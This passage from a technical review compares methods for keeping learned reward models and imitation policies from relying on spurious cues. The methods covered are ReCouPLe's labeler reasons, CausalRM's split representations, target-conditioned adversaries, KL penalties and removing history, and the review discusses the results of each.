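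Labelers don't need to explain every choice. ReCouPLe was trained with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, and the rest went through ordinary training. Its accuracy on picking after the swap was 78%, compared with 82% with all the reasons and 54% for a standard single-task model trained without reasons. With 16 different phrasings per task, accuracy on picking rose to 87%, even though some phrasings mentioned the colour, as in "red cube is larger".

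### When the reason is wrong

All of these reasons came from a program with access to the true reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable, but they did not test wrong ones.

A wrong reason could easily do more harm than a missing one, because an ordinary comparison favours neither explanation, while a wrong reason favours the false cue. If the labeler says "the cube is red" when the real reason is size, ReCouPLe's two main terms swap roles. Training then pushes the model to explain the preference by colour and penalises any contribution from size, so it would be safer to let labelers skip the explanation than to require one.

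Scattered mistakes in the reasons should matter less than consistent ones, and the puck experiments may have included a few scattered ones. The program chose each reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward on which the preferred trajectory had the biggest lead. If that trajectory led by 2 points on one part and trailed by 1 on another, the program would cite the second part about 5% of the time, even though it counted against the choice. ReCouPLe still worked, but every reason named something that the true reward depends on.

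A harder case is a labeler who gives a good reason for a choice that a spurious cue caused. They might choose the more fluent of two answers and say it was more accurate. The model would then learn to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, and the stated reason would make the mistake look justified.

Hwang and colleagues' network cannot represent a reason that depends on the order of past events, such as "because it fetched the key first." The network encodes each step separately, so it could learn that the agent visited the key zone, but not whether the agent went there before or after the treasure zone.

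### Separating causal from non-causal features

CausalRM, the language reward model of Yang and colleagues, splits the information in $h$, the vector from which an ordinary reward model computes its score, into two vectors. The first, $z^c$, is meant to hold causal features, and the second, larger vector, $z^{nc}$, is meant to hold everything else. CausalRM computes its score from $z^c$ alone. The method does not require reasons for the preferences or a named spurious cue.

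Four terms in training support this division, besides the usual one for predicting preferences:

$$L_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + \lambda_1 K(z^c) + \lambda_2 K(z^{nc}) + \lambda_3 \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}(z^{nc}).$$

The two $K$ terms are KL divergences that penalize the model for storing information in each vector. The squared term keeps $h$ recoverable from the two vectors together, so the model doesn't discard information. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of an adversary, a small extra network trained to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$. The rest of the model is trained to increase this error.

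This does not obviously remove spurious cues. The adversary pushes information that predicts preferences out of $z^{nc}$, and that includes spurious cues. Only the penalty for storing information pushes them out of $z^c$, and that penalty applies to causal features too. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can recover the causal features under certain conditions. One condition is that the learned $z^c$ has the same distribution in several environments where the cues behave differently, but the training objective has no term that compares environments.

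The case for CausalRM therefore rests on its results, which are good. In one test, Yang and colleagues added a spurious cue, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. They then tested the models on data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. A standard model was 59.2% accurate, 11.4 points lower than when trained on the original data. CausalRM was 70.6% accurate, a drop of 1.7 points. Two methods for which the researchers had specified the cue to ignore reached 66.7% and 67.1%.

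Yang and colleagues also compared the average reward for correct mathematical solutions of different lengths. After scaling, the standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for the two methods set up to ignore length. This is weaker evidence than a test that lengthened the same solution, because long and short solutions may come from different kinds of problem.

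A reward model could be insensitive to spurious cues because it is insensitive to everything, so the CausalRM evaluation also tested whether scores respond to correctness. When the final answer in a correct solution was replaced with a wrong one and the rest was left unchanged, CausalRM's score fell 86% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard reward model. When a wrong final answer was replaced with the correct one, CausalRM's score rose 87% of the time and the standard model's rose 64% of the time.

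Policies trained with CausalRM got 89.6% of problems right on five mathematics tests from outside the training data, compared with 83.1% for policies trained with a standard reward model. But GoalRM, an earlier method that learns better representations without separating causal from non-causal features, reached 88.5%, so most of the improvement is possible without that separation.

Removing parts of CausalRM did not settle how it works. Removing both penalties for storing information reduced accuracy in the planted-phrase test to 46%, so the model needs at least one of them. Removing only the penalty on $z^c$ reduced accuracy by just half a point, although that is the one term that should keep the phrase from affecting the score. The planted phrase was also the same every time and unrelated to what the user said, so the test doesn't show whether CausalRM would ignore an opinion from an earlier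 turn. Yang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

### Removing only the surplus information about the past

Wen and colleagues use an adversary to target a known history cue. Their imitation policies could infer the expert's previous action from two frames and tended to repeat it. One possible response is to train an adversary to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the policy's internal features $e_t$, and train the features to make it fail. But features that hide the previous action also predict the next one poorly, because the expert's consecutive actions are usually similar.

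Wen and colleagues' solution is to tell the adversary the correct next action $a_t$, which is the target of the prediction. The features then train to maximise

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t),$$

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains for someone who already knows the next one. Consider a driver who is about to brake. Anyone who knows this can guess that the driver was probably braking a moment ago, so the features lose nothing by being consistent with that guess. They are penalised only if they make the previous action easier to recover than it already was. Wen and colleagues call this a target-conditioned adversary. They combined it with an information bottleneck, which charges for information in the features as CausalRM does.

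| Environment | Two frames, no adversary | Adversary not told the target, with bottleneck | Target-conditioned adversary alone | Target-conditioned adversary and bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1750 | 1629 | 1970 | 2150 |
| Hopper | 293 | 322 | 683 | 1086 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 607 | 696 | 671 |
| Reacher | −64 | −55 | −57 | −54 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1310 | 929 | 1296 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 795 | 1260 | 1250 |

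The full method outperformed plain history in all six environments. Giving the adversary the target made a large difference in Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, but almost none in Reacher and Walker2d.

Measurements in Hopper confirm that the target-conditioned adversary worked as intended when used alone. Adding the features to the next action made the previous action hardly any easier to recover. The policy's error in predicting the expert's next action rose about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, while its reward more than doubled. The improvement was not significant in Wen and colleagues' experiments with images.

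They tested the method only on policies. Applying it to a reward model would first require naming a cue for the adversary to detect, such as the step count or the time spent in the treasure zone. It would also require a target, which is harder to supply. In imitation learning, the expert's action is known at every step, but a preference label compares two whole trajectories and doesn't give the true reward for each step, which the model is trained to estimate.

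One adaptation would give the adversary the features of both trajectories and the label, and train it to predict which agent spent longer in the treasure zone. But the label is only one bit, so it would do little to protect legitimate features such as the key. Agents with the key tend to stay longer there, so an adversary given the label could still improve its guess by inferring from the features which agent had the key. Training would then push the reward model to discard the key along with the false cue. Numerical returns would be a better target than the label, because they would account for more of the legitimate connection between having the key and staying. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial reward model, which had no such protection, helped only when the data included some mismatched examples.

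### Keeping the policy close to the training data

If a reward model is reliable only near its training data, another option is to keep the policy near that data. Tien and colleagues tried this with the classifier they had used to estimate the KL divergence between the reward model's training data and the policy's behaviour. During policy training, they subtracted $\lambda$ times this estimate from the learned reward, trying values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. The penalty did not reduce reward misidentification, and they report that performance became even worse.

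Tien and colleagues think the policy learned to exploit the classifier too. The classifier was a learned function with its own gaps, trained in advance and then kept fixed, so a policy could learn behaviour that the reward model overrated and the classifier misclassified as training data. They still expect that some penalty of this kind could work.

Later results from Rank2Reward are more encouraging in one respect, because policies trained with its combined reward learned real tasks. Its classifier compares the expert's frames with those of the policy in training, so it uses data on what the policy currently does, unlike Tien and colleagues' fixed classifier. It also pulls the policy towards successful behaviour, whereas staying close to Tien and colleagues' training data did not guarantee quality, because that data included random actions.

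Keeping a policy close to ordinary behaviour can't remove a false cue that is already common in that behaviour. Luo and colleagues' drawer robot, for example, could open the wrong drawer more often even under a strong penalty for leaving its initial policy. Hwang and colleagues trained their policies offline, from fixed recordings, which usually keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour. When the colours were swapped, policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards still succeeded more often than those trained on the standard model's rewards, so restricting the policy had not made the reward model's mistakes harmless.

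The penalty also does little to stop the reward model from relying on spurious cues in the order of events, because the classifier judges each step separately. A classifier that received the history would have too few varied histories to learn from, as the reward model does.

### Removing history altogether

Leaving out a suspect history input stops the reward model from using any false cue found only in that input, but it also removes any real cause the input carried. Tien and colleagues found both effects with ordinary inputs. Leaving out distractors greatly improved the policies in Reacher, while hiding the food ruined them in Feeding.

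Suppose that 20% of comparisons depend on whether the agent had the key, and that a reward model with a record of the past gets 95% of all comparisons right. Without the record, it would get half of that 20% right by guessing and 95% of the rest, for a total of 86%. Removing the record is then worthwhile only if false cues in it would mislead the model on more than 9% of comparisons. These numbers are made up, and the calculation ignores that training a policy on the model can make the misleading cases far more common than they were in the data. It also assumes random guessing, whereas a model without the record would fall back on a correlate such as a long stay in the treasure zone.

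Wen and colleagues directly compared removing history with filtering it, though in policies rather than reward models. The policies with filtered history beat the single-frame policies in all six environments, including Humanoid, where using unfiltered history had been slightly worse than using none.

Filtering requires knowing which part of the past is misleading. A developer who instead knows which past event matters can replace the raw history with a record of that event, like the "scratched" flag or a hand-written record of the key. Such a record can't drift, although the model could still misuse its other inputs. The record also leaves out any other past event the labeler cares about.
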